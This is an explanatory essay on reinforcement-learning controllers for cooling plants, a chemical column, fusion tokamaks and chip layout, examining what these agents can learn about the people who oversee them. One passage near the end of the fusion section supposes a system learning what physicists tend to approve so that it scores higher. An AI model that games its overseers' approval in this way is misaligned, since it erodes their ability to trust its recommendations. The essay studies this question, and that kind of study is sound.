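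There is some disagreement about whether Google's system used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case, because it could have been predictive control, which forecasts the results of possible actions and picks the best. But Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, say the core of their own reinforcement-learning algorithm is similar to Google's system. The label makes little difference to what the system could learn about people, because in both cases neural networks learned from plant records how settings affect energy and temperature. Nobody has reported using them to predict what staff would do.

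### Live tests in two occupied buildings

People had a more direct effect on the controller that Luo and colleagues built. The team tested it with Trane Technologies, which supplies building-management systems, on a university's chiller plant and on a building that contained shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Cooling demand in such places can change often as people come and go, whereas the team describes demand in a Google data centre as relatively stable.

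Luo and colleagues compared the learning controller with Trane's existing controller, a set of fixed rules based on physics and experience, which engineers had tuned before the tests. The two controllers ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site, so each ran on every weekday once a fortnight. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and building loads. The learning controller used about 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the mixed-use building. This is a much better design than Google's comparison with the past, though the tests missed the extremes of summer and winter.

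The controller compares up to 100,000 combinations of settings. For each combination, ten neural networks predict the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 readings that must stay within limits. The controller drops combinations that would probably break a limit and usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, marking down those for which the networks' predictions disagree. In 5 per cent of cases, it instead tries a promising combination whose effects are uncertain. The engineers retrained the networks daily.

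Facility managers influenced the controller mainly through the limits. They could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance. The list eventually grew to 59 limits on actions and 24 on readings. Some of these conflicted, and when that left the controller with no permitted action, it handed the plant back to Trane's rules. The engineers also noticed that Trane's controller sometimes did things the new one was not allowed to do, and they relaxed the limits with Trane's help.

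A good deal of human judgement therefore reached the controller, but with little information about the people behind it. For example, a limit might require a certain water temperature to stay below 45 °F (about 7 °C) without indicating who wanted this or why. Some limits included values that managers could change later. A controller could in principle learn when managers tend to change them, but it can read the current value, and with a 15-minute horizon it would gain little from predicting the next one.

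Staff also decided whether the controller ran. An operator had to flip a switch before the plant would accept the controller's settings, and either Trane or the DeepMind team could turn it off. What an agent might learn from these interventions depends on how its training treats them.

### Whose past decisions are in the logs?

In cooling plants, the records used for offline learning often come from another machine, which follows rules that people wrote or tuned.

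Luo and colleagues had less than a year of records from Trane's rule-based controller. They expected these to be useful in the way expert demonstrations are, but the rules were so regular that many settings hardly ever changed. The networks learned to predict energy use from the weather, load and other readings without using the settings, so their predictions fit the records but were useless for choosing the next settings.

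To correct this, the engineers used experts' knowledge of cooling plants to list a few dozen relationships that a good model should reproduce, such as the energy wasted when two chillers run at a load that one could handle. They also picked 50 useful readings from the 176 available. The networks still missed the effect of running more pumps. The engineers eventually trained them only on records from the learning controller itself, though there were about ten times as many from the old rules. They did this to improve control, but it also removed much of the rule-writers' influence on the training data.

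A test at Google had already measured the disadvantage of relying on old records. Each air handler on a server floor had its own simple controller, which staff tuned by hand. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Lu and colleagues replaced these controllers with model-predictive control, which uses a model to plan a sequence of actions, carries out the first and then plans again, in this case every 30 seconds.

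They compared three ways of getting the model:

- three hours of random adjustments to fans and valves, within safe ranges
- a week of records from the old controllers, which contained 56 times as much data
- three hours of records from a controller that always chose what currently looked best

Under comparable conditions, the controller that used the old records cost about 7 per cent more to run than the one that had explored at random, and the third cost about 27 per cent more. The old controllers had kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water. A model could fit their records by learning this rule, without learning how fans and valves affect temperature. Somebody chose the rule, so it is a trace of people, and here it probably made the model worse at controlling the cooling.

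The best version of the new controller cost about 9 per cent less than the old system. Each version ran for only about a day, so Lazic and colleagues called for longer tests to measure the saving more precisely.

Random exploration is not always acceptable, however, and some researchers have found ways to get more out of old records. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for a commercial data centre in China entirely on its past operation. The records again came from conventional controllers, which in most data centres staff tune by hand and set conservatively to prevent overheating. For each recorded situation s and recorded action a, the training looks for a policy π that makes this expression as large as possible on average:

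w·Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² − P

Q is the total future reward that a network predicts for the policy's action, and w sets how much this prediction counts. The squared term penalises the policy for departing from what the old controller did. P penalises actions for which the learned model of the room would break the symmetry that the basic laws of physics work equally well with time running backwards. This helps the model make sensible predictions about situations the records do not cover.

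If the old controller ran a fan at 80 per cent of its maximum speed and the new policy chooses 60 per cent, the penalty is (0.6 − 0.8)², or 0.04. The change is worthwhile only if it improves the predicted reward enough to outweigh the penalty. The policy therefore inherits some of the staff's caution through the controllers they tuned. It would stay just as close to the recorded actions of a badly designed machine, because the penalty doesn't depend on why those actions were chosen.

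The data centre's operator first allowed the policy to control 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room, then 6 and finally all of them. Zhan and colleagues observed no temperature violations over about 2,000 hours in 2024. The cooling units used 14 to 18 per cent less energy, relative to the servers' energy use, than under conventional control when both were tested in the same week, and 16 to 21 per cent less in the autumn. The autumn figures are less certain because they were compared with conventional control in May, and the change of season may have affected the result.

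Meta's system relies much less on past decisions. In *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), the agent starts from a recorded state of the building, tries many airflow set points in a simulator and learns from those with the best results. The old controller's choice need not affect which set points those are. People's choices reach the agent through the simulator instead, because engineers had to describe the building, its equipment and how its other controls work. In a pilot that began in 2021, the agent cut the energy used by supply fans by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent on average. By 2024, Meta was extending the method to its other existing data centres.

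### A distillation column that operators used to run by hand

Some plant records contain people's moment-to-moment decisions. ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. A distillation column separates the butadiene from other substances by boiling them, which is difficult because their boiling points are close together. The plant has to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level, and it saves steam by using more waste heat. Conventional controllers could not do both, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

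ENEOS and Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, built a simulator from the plant's data and trained a reinforcement-learning agent in it. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an account of an ENEOS manager's talk in 2026, engineers then checked the agent's actions against plant data and their own knowledge. They went back to training when its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the valve settings they accepted.

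The agent then controlled the valves directly for 35 days (840 hours) in January and February 2022. Operators never took over, and the product never fell outside its specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had formally adopted the system after almost a year of field testing. By 2026 it had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance. ENEOS says the system uses about 40 per cent less steam than manual control did. This is the longest run among these cases, but the evidence comes from ENEOS, the customer, and Yokogawa, the seller, which also sponsored the 2026 article.

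The operators' habits could have reached the agent through the simulator. Its builders used data from a column that operators had been adjusting by hand, so the simulator was likely to be most accurate for the sort of adjustments those operators made. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff recall that the agent sometimes moved the valves in ways that people "would never think of". During the 35 days, nervous operators rang a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the agent.

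These calls would have revealed a lot about what the operators believed. The agent could observe the column, but nothing suggests that it had access to the calls. Because nobody took over during those 35 days, it also had no overrides from which to learn what makes operators intervene.

Information about people is more likely to reach the controller through the engineers' reviews. When a team sends hard-to-explain behaviour back for more training, it selects for policies that people find easy to explain. Kumar and Garrabrant expected this pressure from repeated debugging to be relatively weak, and it probably was weak here. The engineers chose between policies for two valves a limited number of times, and the agent did not need a model of the engineers to pass their reviews.

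### What plant readings can reveal about people

Plant data reflect people's routines. Luo and colleagues found that the load in their buildings roughly followed daily and weekly cycles, much like the invented load in the oscillator example. Meta's airflow set point also rises and falls partly because server load changes with the time of day. The people who cause that pattern may be far from the building, using the company's services on their phones.

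People who maintain the plant also leave traces in its data. Temperature sensors drift until somebody recalibrates them, and then the readings jump. Chillers lose efficiency as dirt builds up and regain it immediately after cleaning. The controller in Luo and colleagues' tests learned to correct for one sensor that read 2 °F too high. Daily retraining would let it adjust after a repair, which would require it to represent the change in the sensor but not the technician who made it.

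Carbon dioxide sensors allow more detailed inferences, and building engineers often use them to estimate whether a room is occupied. A person at a desk breathes out roughly 0.005 litres of carbon dioxide each second. If ventilation brings in 50 litres of outdoor air a second, each person eventually raises the concentration by 0.005 / 50, or 100 parts per million. A steady reading of 300 parts per million above the outdoor level therefore suggests three people. The estimate lags behind changes in occupancy. In a 150-cubic-metre room with this ventilation, the concentration takes about 50 minutes to complete 63 per cent of its rise after somebody arrives.

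An electricity meter can serve the same purpose, because people switch on lights, computers and kettles. Suppose an office is occupied for 40 of the week's 168 hours, and its power use exceeds some threshold in 90 per cent of the occupied hours and 10 per cent of the empty ones. A program that reports "occupied" whenever power exceeds the threshold, and "empty" otherwise, is right 90 per cent of the time, but about a quarter of its "occupied" reports are false. A program that always reports "empty" is right 76 per cent of the time. In an office with regular hours, a guess based on the time and day would also do well, so the accuracy of a meter-based method means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of such a guess.

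A chiller plant's readings show much less detail about people because they combine heat from the sun, outdoor air, lights, machines and bodies across an entire building. A seated person gives off about 100 watts, so a thousand people produce about 100 kilowatts. Luo and colleagues give examples of loads between about 700 and 2,800 kilowatts, of which a thousand people's body heat would make up between 4 and 14 per cent. A change in the weather could easily hide that contribution. People also add heat by using lights and computers, and a model that also used the calendar might estimate roughly how busy the building was, but it could hardly identify who was there or what they were doing.

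None of these studies tested whether a cooling or plant controller had inferred occupancy, let alone what people intended. Energy savings cannot show that it had, because a controller that only reads the current load could also achieve them. The design of Lazic and colleagues' controller nearly rules out such an inference. Its model covers the last two and a half minutes of temperatures, pressures and control settings, and the controller plans as though server load will stay constant. It reacts when users become busier, but its model cannot store their routine. The neural networks of Luo and colleagues are more flexible and could encode some of that routine, but with up-to-date load readings and a 15-minute horizon, this would probably have been of little use.

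Luo and colleagues also did not give their controller the decisions for which a forecast of people's movements would have helped most. To avoid wear, a chiller should not turn on and off more than once in two hours. Before turning one off, a controller has to judge whether the others can cope for the next two hours, when a lunchtime crowd might arrive. The team left this decision to handwritten rules. They also left out the order in which the chillers take turns, because it would have required predictions weeks ahead. A controller that made these decisions would have more use for a model of how the building's occupants behave. Engineers have a reason to build such a controller, since Lazic and colleagues suggest that planning with predicted server loads, instead of treating changes in load as noise, would probably make cooling more efficient.

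## What reaches a fusion-plasma controller from people?

A cooling plant changes over minutes, so its staff have time to step in. The plasma in a fusion experiment can escape control within a few thousandths of a second, too fast for anyone to take over by hand. People therefore have little to do with the controller while it runs, but they plan every experiment, and some controllers learn entirely from records of those experiments.

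### Why a plasma needs constant control

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, such as those of hydrogen, in a plasma that can be hotter than the centre of the sun. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold this plasma inside a doughnut-shaped vacuum vessel. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) explains that one set of coils and an electric current in the plasma together wind the field lines into spirals that confine the particles. Another set, the poloidal coils, controls the plasma's position and shape. Physicists call a single run of the machine a shot. On TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, shots with learned controllers last one or two seconds.

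A plasma that is taller than it is wide holds heat better, but it is unstable. If it drifts up or down, magnetic forces push it further the same way. In one TCV experiment, the drift's growth rate was about 1,400 per second, so an uncorrected drift of 1 mm would have grown to about 4 mm after one millisecond and nearly 7 cm after three. The controller acted 10,000 times a second, which limited the growth between actions to about 15 per cent. When control fails, the plasma can collapse suddenly. This collapse, called a disruption, can damage the vessel of a large tokamak.

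Engineers have usually calculated the coil currents for each experiment in advance and added separate feedback controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape. They must redo much of this work whenever physicists want a new shape.

### Training in a simulated tokamak

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced these controllers with a single neural network. The team, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, first set targets for the plasma at each moment of a shot, including its current and the outline of its cross-section.

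An agent then practised in FGE, a simulator built from the equations of physics. FGE calculates the currents in the coils and the vessel, and finds the plasma shape for which magnetic forces balance the plasma's pressure. It uses a few adjustable numbers to describe properties such as pressure and electrical resistance, rather than calculating how heat spreads through the plasma. For each practice run, the researchers drew these numbers at random from ranges they had identified in experimental data. They hid the numbers from the agent, so its policy had to work across the whole range. They also imitated the delays and noise of the real sensors and power supplies.

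At each step, the agent received 92 magnetic and electrical readings along with the current targets, and chose a voltage for each of 19 coils. Training used an actor-critic method, which has two networks. The actor is the policy, which chooses the voltages, and the critic estimates the total future reward that an action will bring. Training shifts the actor towards actions with higher estimates. The critic could be large and have a memory because the team needed it only during training. The actor had to compute the voltages within 50 millionths of a second, so the team gave it a smaller network without a memory. Training usually took one to three days, with 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel.

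The policy then ran on TCV without further training. A conventional controller started each plasma and handed control to the policy at a set time. In the first test, the policy raised the plasma current, stretched the plasma, moved it by 10 cm and returned it to its starting condition. Its typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in a current of up to 150 kiloamperes, and 0.75 cm in the plasma's outline. Other policies produced several shapes that physicists want to study, and one held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. Degrave and colleagues think conventional methods could probably have done this too, but only after a lot of design work.

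The simulator contains no people. Human choices shaped its equations, the ranges of the hidden numbers and the starting state of each run, which the team reconstructed from an earlier TCV shot. These choices are at most traces of people. The policy acts only on its latest readings and targets, so it cannot track what anybody has done. The critic could retain information about past events, but only simulated ones. This leaves very little room for a model of human behaviour, and the policy doesn't need one, because its targets specify what the physicists want as currents and coordinates.

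### Turning errors into a reward

The reward is another way for engineers' judgement to reach the policy. For each quantity, the engineers choose a "good" error, at which the agent gets full marks, and a "bad" error, at which it gets very few. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, use a formula that amounts to

q(e) = min(1, 2 / (1 + 19^((e − good)/(bad − good))))

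where e is the error and q is the score. The score is 1 at the good value or better, 0.1 at the bad value, and close to 0 well beyond it.

For the plasma's outline, Degrave and colleagues' settings were 0.005 and 0.05, apparently in metres. Tracey and colleagues also tried a stricter pair, 0 and 0.025. The formula gives these scores:

| Error in outline | Good 0.5 cm, bad 5 cm | Good 0 cm, bad 2.5 cm |
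|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cm | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 cm | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1 cm | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 |

With the looser settings, an agent gains nothing by reducing its error from 0.5 cm to 0.2 cm. The stricter settings reward that reduction, but an agent that starts with a 5 cm error scores almost nothing and gets little indication of how to improve.

A weighted average then combines the scores into a single reward:

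R = Σ wᵢ qᵢ e^(α qᵢ) / Σ wᵢ e^(α qᵢ)

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, not the error. The weights wᵢ set the importance of each quantity, and α sets how much the worst score counts. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 for current and 0.3 for shape, with equal weights. If α is 0, its reward is the ordinary average, 0.6. If α is −5, its reward falls to 0.33, so the agent gains most by improving the shape.

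Engineers also added reward terms after seeing what agents did. In some early shots, the policy put mechanical forces on the machine by running different currents through two sets of coils, so the team rewarded it for keeping those currents close together. As with the limits at Trane's test sites, the policy received the correction but no information about the people who made it. It does not even receive the reward during a real shot, because the system calculates rewards only in training.

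### Better scores and mixed results

Tracey and colleagues' stricter reward reduced the simulated error in the outline of a simple plasma by 65 per cent, from 0.57 cm to 0.20 cm. They also tried a harder shape, the "snowflake", which spreads the plasma's exhaust over more of the wall. It has two points, close together, where the magnetic field in the cross-section vanishes. Using the strict reward from the start of training worked badly for this shape, because agents often failed to form it at all and so learned little from the reward. When the researchers started with the looser reward and then switched to the strict one, the error in the position of the two points fell by 57 per cent.

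Because the policy had no memory, it could not keep the running total of past errors that ordinary controllers use. The researchers therefore calculated the average error so far in the plasma current and gave it to the policy as an extra reading, which greatly reduced the lasting error in the current. Splitting long practice runs into shorter pieces also cut the training time for one task from about 40 hours to 10.

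The results on TCV itself were less consistent. In one shot each, the strict reward produced an error of 0.86 cm in the simple plasma's outline and the looser reward 0.70 cm, although the strict reward had produced the smaller error in simulation. In the snowflake test, the position error was 1.74 cm, down from 3.66 cm in an earlier experiment, but the plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after the policy took over. Tracey and colleagues conclude that the difference between the simulator and the machine now matters nearly as much as further improvement in simulation. They suggest correcting the simulator or the policy with data from real experiments, which would also give people's past choices more influence.

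They also suggest that a single large model could eventually learn to control many kinds of shot. Predicting people might be of some use to such a model. If physicists sent it new targets during a shot, it could do better by guessing the next one and starting to change the coil currents early. This would require a small behavioural model of which shapes physicists tend to ask for next. Physicists could make such guesses unnecessary by sending the whole plan at the start.

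### Learning from past shots

Some problems, such as the tearing instability, have no physics simulator fast enough to train an agent. In this instability, magnetic field lines inside the plasma break and reconnect, forming "islands" that can grow until the plasma disrupts. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model on data from past experiments at the DIII-D fusion facility in San Diego and used it in place of a simulator.

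The researchers used a magnetic sensor's signal to label which parts of each past shot were stable. They then trained a neural network to predict the plasma's pressure and its "tearability", a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the likelihood of a tearing instability 25 milliseconds later. To train the controller, they drew plasma conditions at random from the archive. The controller chose a heating power and a plasma shape, and the network predicted the result. The reward was

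R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise

where β is a standard measure of plasma pressure, T is the predicted tearability and k is the highest tearability that the researchers would accept. With k at 0.5, a plasma with a pressure of 2.3 earns 2.3 if its tearability is 0.4, but −0.1 if its tearability is 0.6. The controller should therefore raise the pressure as far as it can without crossing the threshold.

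Conventional control at a pressure of 2.3 had ended in a disruption. With k at 0.5 or 0.7, the learned controller kept the plasma going until the planned end of the shot's main phase. With k at 0.2, it was very cautious and repeatedly reduced the heating power to a minimum that staff had set for a different reason. The network predicted an approaching instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, but the controller could not reduce the power any further.

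This minimum worked like an automatic override. The controller hadn't learned to account for it because the researchers had left it out of training. If they had included it, the controller might have learned to avoid conditions that required less power than the minimum. It would have needed no information about the staff who set the limit to do this, only the limit itself.

Char and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Control*, also used DIII-D's records, because every shot is extremely expensive. They trained a model on the records to predict how the plasma responds, then used the model to train a controller. They tested both on the machine, using the model to plan actuator settings in advance and the controller to correct them during the shot. Sonker, Kaga and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in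 Tokamaks*, similarly trained a controller to adjust how fast different parts of the plasma rotate. They report promising results on DIII-D and difficulties caused by limited past data.

### What experimenters chose to try

An archive of shots contains only the experiments that somebody thought worth running. Seo and colleagues note that in normal experiments the control settings stay fixed throughout a shot, so each shot provides only one data point about them. Automatic controllers also shape the records. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a DIII-D dataset whose actions include direct settings such as heating power, as well as target values of density and shape for a lower-level controller to reach. In *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), even the agent's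 goal came from the archive, which was to reproduce the measurements from a chosen past shot.

Degrave and colleagues considered using TCV's archive to improve their policies, but doubted that the data were diverse enough. Different coil voltages can produce the same plasma shape, and past shots may include only some of them. For a new shape there may be no data at all, and collecting some requires a controller that can already produce the shape. They did not measure how narrow the archive was. Seo and colleagues came closer to such a measurement by comparing the conditions in their own experiments with those in the training data. The experiments were neither at the centre of the data nor far outside it.

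Records can also mislead a model about cause and effect when experimenters choose settings based on what they know about the plasma. Suppose a team runs 100 shots with fragile plasmas and 100 with robust ones, using low heating power in 90 of the fragile shots but only 10 of the robust ones. At low power, 40 per cent of fragile plasmas and 5 per cent of robust ones become unstable. At high power, 60 per cent of fragile plasmas and 10 per cent of robust ones do. Low power is safer for both kinds of plasma, yet across the whole archive 36.5 per cent of low-power shots become unstable, compared with 15 per cent of high-power shots. A model that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would learn to avoid low power, because the team mostly used it as a precaution on plasmas that were already more likely to become unstable.

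Seo and colleagues' network is less likely to make this mistake because it uses detailed profiles of temperature, density, rotation and other properties, which should show much of what makes a plasma fragile. But the mistake would be difficult to rule out entirely, because lowering the pressure can cause tearing under some conditions. A surprising pattern in the records may therefore come from the plasma or from the people who ran it.

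In this example, the model contains only a trace of the team's beliefs. To learn how experimenters behave, a system would need data on how they respond to events, which tokamak experimenters mostly do between shots. After a disruption, for instance, they may lower the pressure for the next attempt. Seo and colleagues' training method could hardly teach the controller this, because it used plasma conditions in random order and looked only 25 milliseconds ahead. It also rewarded the controller for its own choices, not for matching the experimenters'.

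A controller trained on the archive can therefore contain more traces of people than one trained in a physics simulator, but little in either kind of training favours forming a behavioural model. A network trained to imitate the archive's settings, however, would predict what people and their automatic controllers had done. To the extent that people had chosen those settings, it would have a behavioural model by definition.

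### Fusion control in late 2026

Both methods have spread. Next Step Fusion, a company in Luxembourg, trained a magnetic controller in a simulator and tested it on DIII-D, which is nearly twice the size of TCV. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues report in *Advanced Magnetic Plasma Control Enabled by Reinforcement Learning* that the controller turns sensor readings directly into commands, without first reconstructing the plasma's shape. In NS Energy's *AI Brings Smarter Control to Fusion*, the company's founder contrasts simulator training with the usual practice of using past experiments to teach a system which scenarios were good and which were bad. He says his method does not necessarily need experimental data, though he is describing his own company's product. Other teams have used environments learned from past shots to train controllers for KSTAR in South Korea and HL-3 in China. In August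 2026, *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* extended the work to another machine.

Researchers at Princeton have built PACMAN, a framework that lets several learned models share their outputs and control a plasma together, and have tested it in five experiments. According to SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun*, it completes a cycle in about 20 milliseconds, while a very focused human operator needs seconds to respond. People still set the overall goals, but they cannot correct individual actions at that speed, so the framework gets few chances to learn from their interventions during a shot.

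DeepMind has continued to develop simulators, and in May 2024 it released the code of one, TORAX, which other groups now use. In October 2026, *Great Sky’s High-Speed AI Chips Analyze Fusion Plasmas*, an announcement in Business News This Week, reported that a new kind of chip had predicted one type of instability from TORAX's simulated signals.

DeepMind is also working with the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems on the company's tokamak, SPARC. Antipov (2026), in *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд*, reports that NVIDIA is involved too, and that a "digital twin", a computer model of the machine, will learn from each of SPARC's shots and, between shots, predict how the plasma will behave. This would combine the two ways of learning, because the twin may start from physics but its corrections will come from shots that people chose to run. It could therefore gradually acquire some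 of the same gaps as an archive.

The system's predictions will also be available when physicists decide what to try next. A system that only forecasts the plasma doesn't need to predict those decisions. But if engineers later had it recommend shots and scored it on how many the physicists accepted, learning what they tend to approve would help it score higher.

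## What reaches a chip-layout agent from people?

A chip-layout agent has no operators, because it works on a chip that does not exist yet. During training it moves rectangles around in one program while another program scores the result. People influence it earlier, by designing the circuit and deciding what the score should reward. For some recent agents, they also supply layouts to imitate.

### Fitting a circuit onto silicon

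Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory subsystem or a control unit. As Google Research's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, a netlist describes each block by listing its components and the wires that must connect them. The large components, mostly memories, are called macros. The small ones, called standard cells, are simple logic gates, and a block can have millions of them. Floorplanning is deciding where on the silicon everything goes.

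Short wires generally make a chip faster and save power. To estimate the length of wire needed to connect a group of components, engineers draw the smallest rectangle that contains them and take half its perimeter. On a grid, this is

(max x − min x + 1) + (max y − min y + 1)

For components at (2, 3), (5, 3) and (4, 7), the estimate is 4 + 5 = 9.

The easiest way to shorten the wires is to pack the components together. But this raises the density, which is the share of each grid square that components cover, and forces more wires through the same few squares. Each square has room for a limited number of wires, and congestion measures how much of that room they take up. Wires that don't fit have to go around, so a layout with short estimated wires can end up with long real ones.

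### One macro at a time

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, presented a reinforcement-learning agent for floorplanning, which Google later named AlphaChip. The team had described the method a year earlier in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The agent starts with an empty grid of about 30 rows and 30 columns and places the macros one by one, largest first. It cannot choose a square where the macro would overlap another or push the density above 60 per cent. After the last macro, a simpler program places the standard cells in a few thousand clusters, treating the wires as springs that pull connected clusters together. Only then does the agent receive a reward:

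R = −wirelength − λ · congestion

Congestion here is the average over the most congested 10 per cent of squares, and the team set λ to 0.01. The reward is a quick proxy for the qualities engineers want. Commercial design software can take more than a day to evaluate one layout properly, and the agent needs hundreds of thousands of attempts.

A graph neural network turns the netlist into numbers for the agent. Each component starts with numbers for its type, size and position. For each connection, the network combines the numbers of the two connected components, and it then gives each component the average over its connections. After several repetitions, a component's numbers also reflect the surrounding part of the circuit. The researchers trained this network to predict the wirelength and congestion of 10,000 layouts, 2,000 for each of five netlists. They collected these layouts from agents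 at various stages of training, so no person drew any of them.

They then pre-trained the agent on up to 20 blocks from TPUs, Google's AI chips. It could lay out an unfamiliar block in less than a second, or produce a better layout after a few hours of practice on that block. Agents pre-trained on 20 blocks did better on a new block than agents pre-trained on two or five.

### How one weight can change the winner

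In the code that Google released later, density is a third term in the score instead of a fixed limit. Its weight is 1 by default, but Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, used 0.5 on the advice of Google engineers. The version they revised in 2025 includes results for BlackParrot, an open-source processor design with 220 macros. The score, which should be low, is

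wirelength + w · density + 0.5 · congestion

where w is the density weight. The last column below shows timing in the finished design, as the total time by which signals miss their deadlines.

| Layout | Wirelength | Density | Congestion | Score, w = 0.5 | Score, w = 1 | Total lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial placer | 0.050 | 0.882 | 1.066 | 1.024 | 1.465 | 356 ns |
| AlphaChip without pre-training | 0.096 | 0.790 | 1.132 | 1.057 | 1.452 | 1,203 ns |
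| Human experts | 0.054 | 1.158 | 1.260 | 1.263 | 1.842 | 322 ns |

The commercial placer's layout scores better than AlphaChip's when w is 0.5 but worse when w is 1, with the ranking reversing at about 0.86. An agent trained with a different weight would also have produced a different layout. An engineer's opinion about how much crowding matters therefore affects what the agent learns to build, although the agent receives only the score.

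The human experts' layout has the worst score at either weight but the best timing. To see how often the proxy is misleading, Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of another processor, Ariane, and measured the rank correlation between the proxy and the final results. The correlation, which is 1 if two measures give the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, was 0.40 for final wirelength but only 0.09 for total lateness. If two of these layouts were compared, the one with the better proxy score would have shorter wires about 70 per cent of the time and better timing about 55 per cent of the time.

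All 30 layouts already had good scores, so this tested fine distinctions. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), three of AlphaChip's creators objected to a similar earlier test because it left out layouts with worse scores. They also argued that machine learning often succeeds with proxies that correlate only weakly with the real goal.

### The dispute over AlphaChip's results

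Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed in 2021 that AlphaChip could take under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human experts on every important measure. In their 2020 paper, the human layouts used for comparison came from a production design team that had spent several weeks refining them with feedback from a commercial tool.

Goldie and colleagues also describe a blind test from May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked anonymous layouts by their final measurements, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip produced the best layout most often, followed by human experts and then two commercial programs. It beat one program on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and beat the other on 15 and lost on 1, with ties on the rest. Hiding the source of each layout was sensible, but nobody outside Google can check the results because the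 blocks are secret and the software licences forbid public comparisons.

Cheng and colleagues published their first tests in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They found that human experts and simulated annealing generally did better than AlphaChip. Simulated annealing is an older method that makes random changes to a layout. It sometimes keeps a change that makes the layout worse, in order to escape a dead end, but does so less and less often as it runs. Goldie and colleagues replied that the tests had not used their method properly. The 2025 revision dealt with most of their objections:

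| Objection to the 2023 tests | Response in the 2025 revision |
|---|---|
| The agent had no pre-training, which on Ariane had reduced 48 hours of training to about 6 | Started from Google's own pre-trained model, but found little time saved on Ariane |
| 26 programs collected experience instead of 512, and training used 8 graphics processors instead of 16 | Used 256 collectors and kept 8 processors, citing Google papers as evidence that this would not reduce quality |
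| Training stopped too early | Allowed up to 400 rounds, twice the suggested number, and repeated runs that failed |
| The designs used old 45 nm and 12 nm technology | Added 7 nm designs |

In the new tests, annealing had a better proxy score than pre-trained AlphaChip in six of nine cases and shorter final wires in seven. But AlphaChip had less total lateness in most of them. Human experts beat AlphaChip on the final measures in five of the six cases with large designs. On BlackParrot in 45 nm technology, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours and annealing used about 900.

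Pre-training did matter for one enlarged version of Ariane with 532 macros. AlphaChip failed to learn this design from scratch but succeeded when it started from Google's pre-trained model. Even then, annealing produced a layout with an estimated wirelength 12 per cent shorter.

In November 2024 Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at the software company Synopsys, published a critique alleging that the 2021 paper involved cherry-picking, misreporting and probable leakage of test data into training. He drew on the 2023 tests and an unpublished study from inside Google. Goldie and colleagues deny the allegations and say he gave no evidence. They add that he did not disclose having co-written the unpublished study, that Synopsys sells competing tools, and that a Google committee had found that the study's experiments did not support its conclusions.

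*Nature*, which published the 2021 paper, had already investigated Markov's concerns. It attached an editor's note to the paper in September 2023, then removed the note and published an addendum a year later. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor as writing that "there is little that actually needs correcting". Cheng and colleagues describe the addendum as a clarification of the methods and results. The addendum upheld the paper, but it could not settle how AlphaChip would perform in the tests Cheng and colleagues ran a year after it was published.

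"That Chip Has Sailed" predates those tests, so it doesn't address them. A separate team at Google reproduced the original results before releasing the code, but Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by outsiders as of November 2025. The human baselines are also hard to compare, because Google's designers worked for weeks, while the experts whose layouts Cheng and colleagues used took less than 12 hours per design. On public designs, the evidence now favours well-tuned conventional methods. AlphaChip may still do better on Google's own blocks, which resemble those used for its pre-training.

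Google has certainly used AlphaChip in its own chips. Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in its successor Trillium and 7 in Axion, a general-purpose processor. They say the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts, even after AlphaChip began to outperform experts on the measurements. The chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own products.

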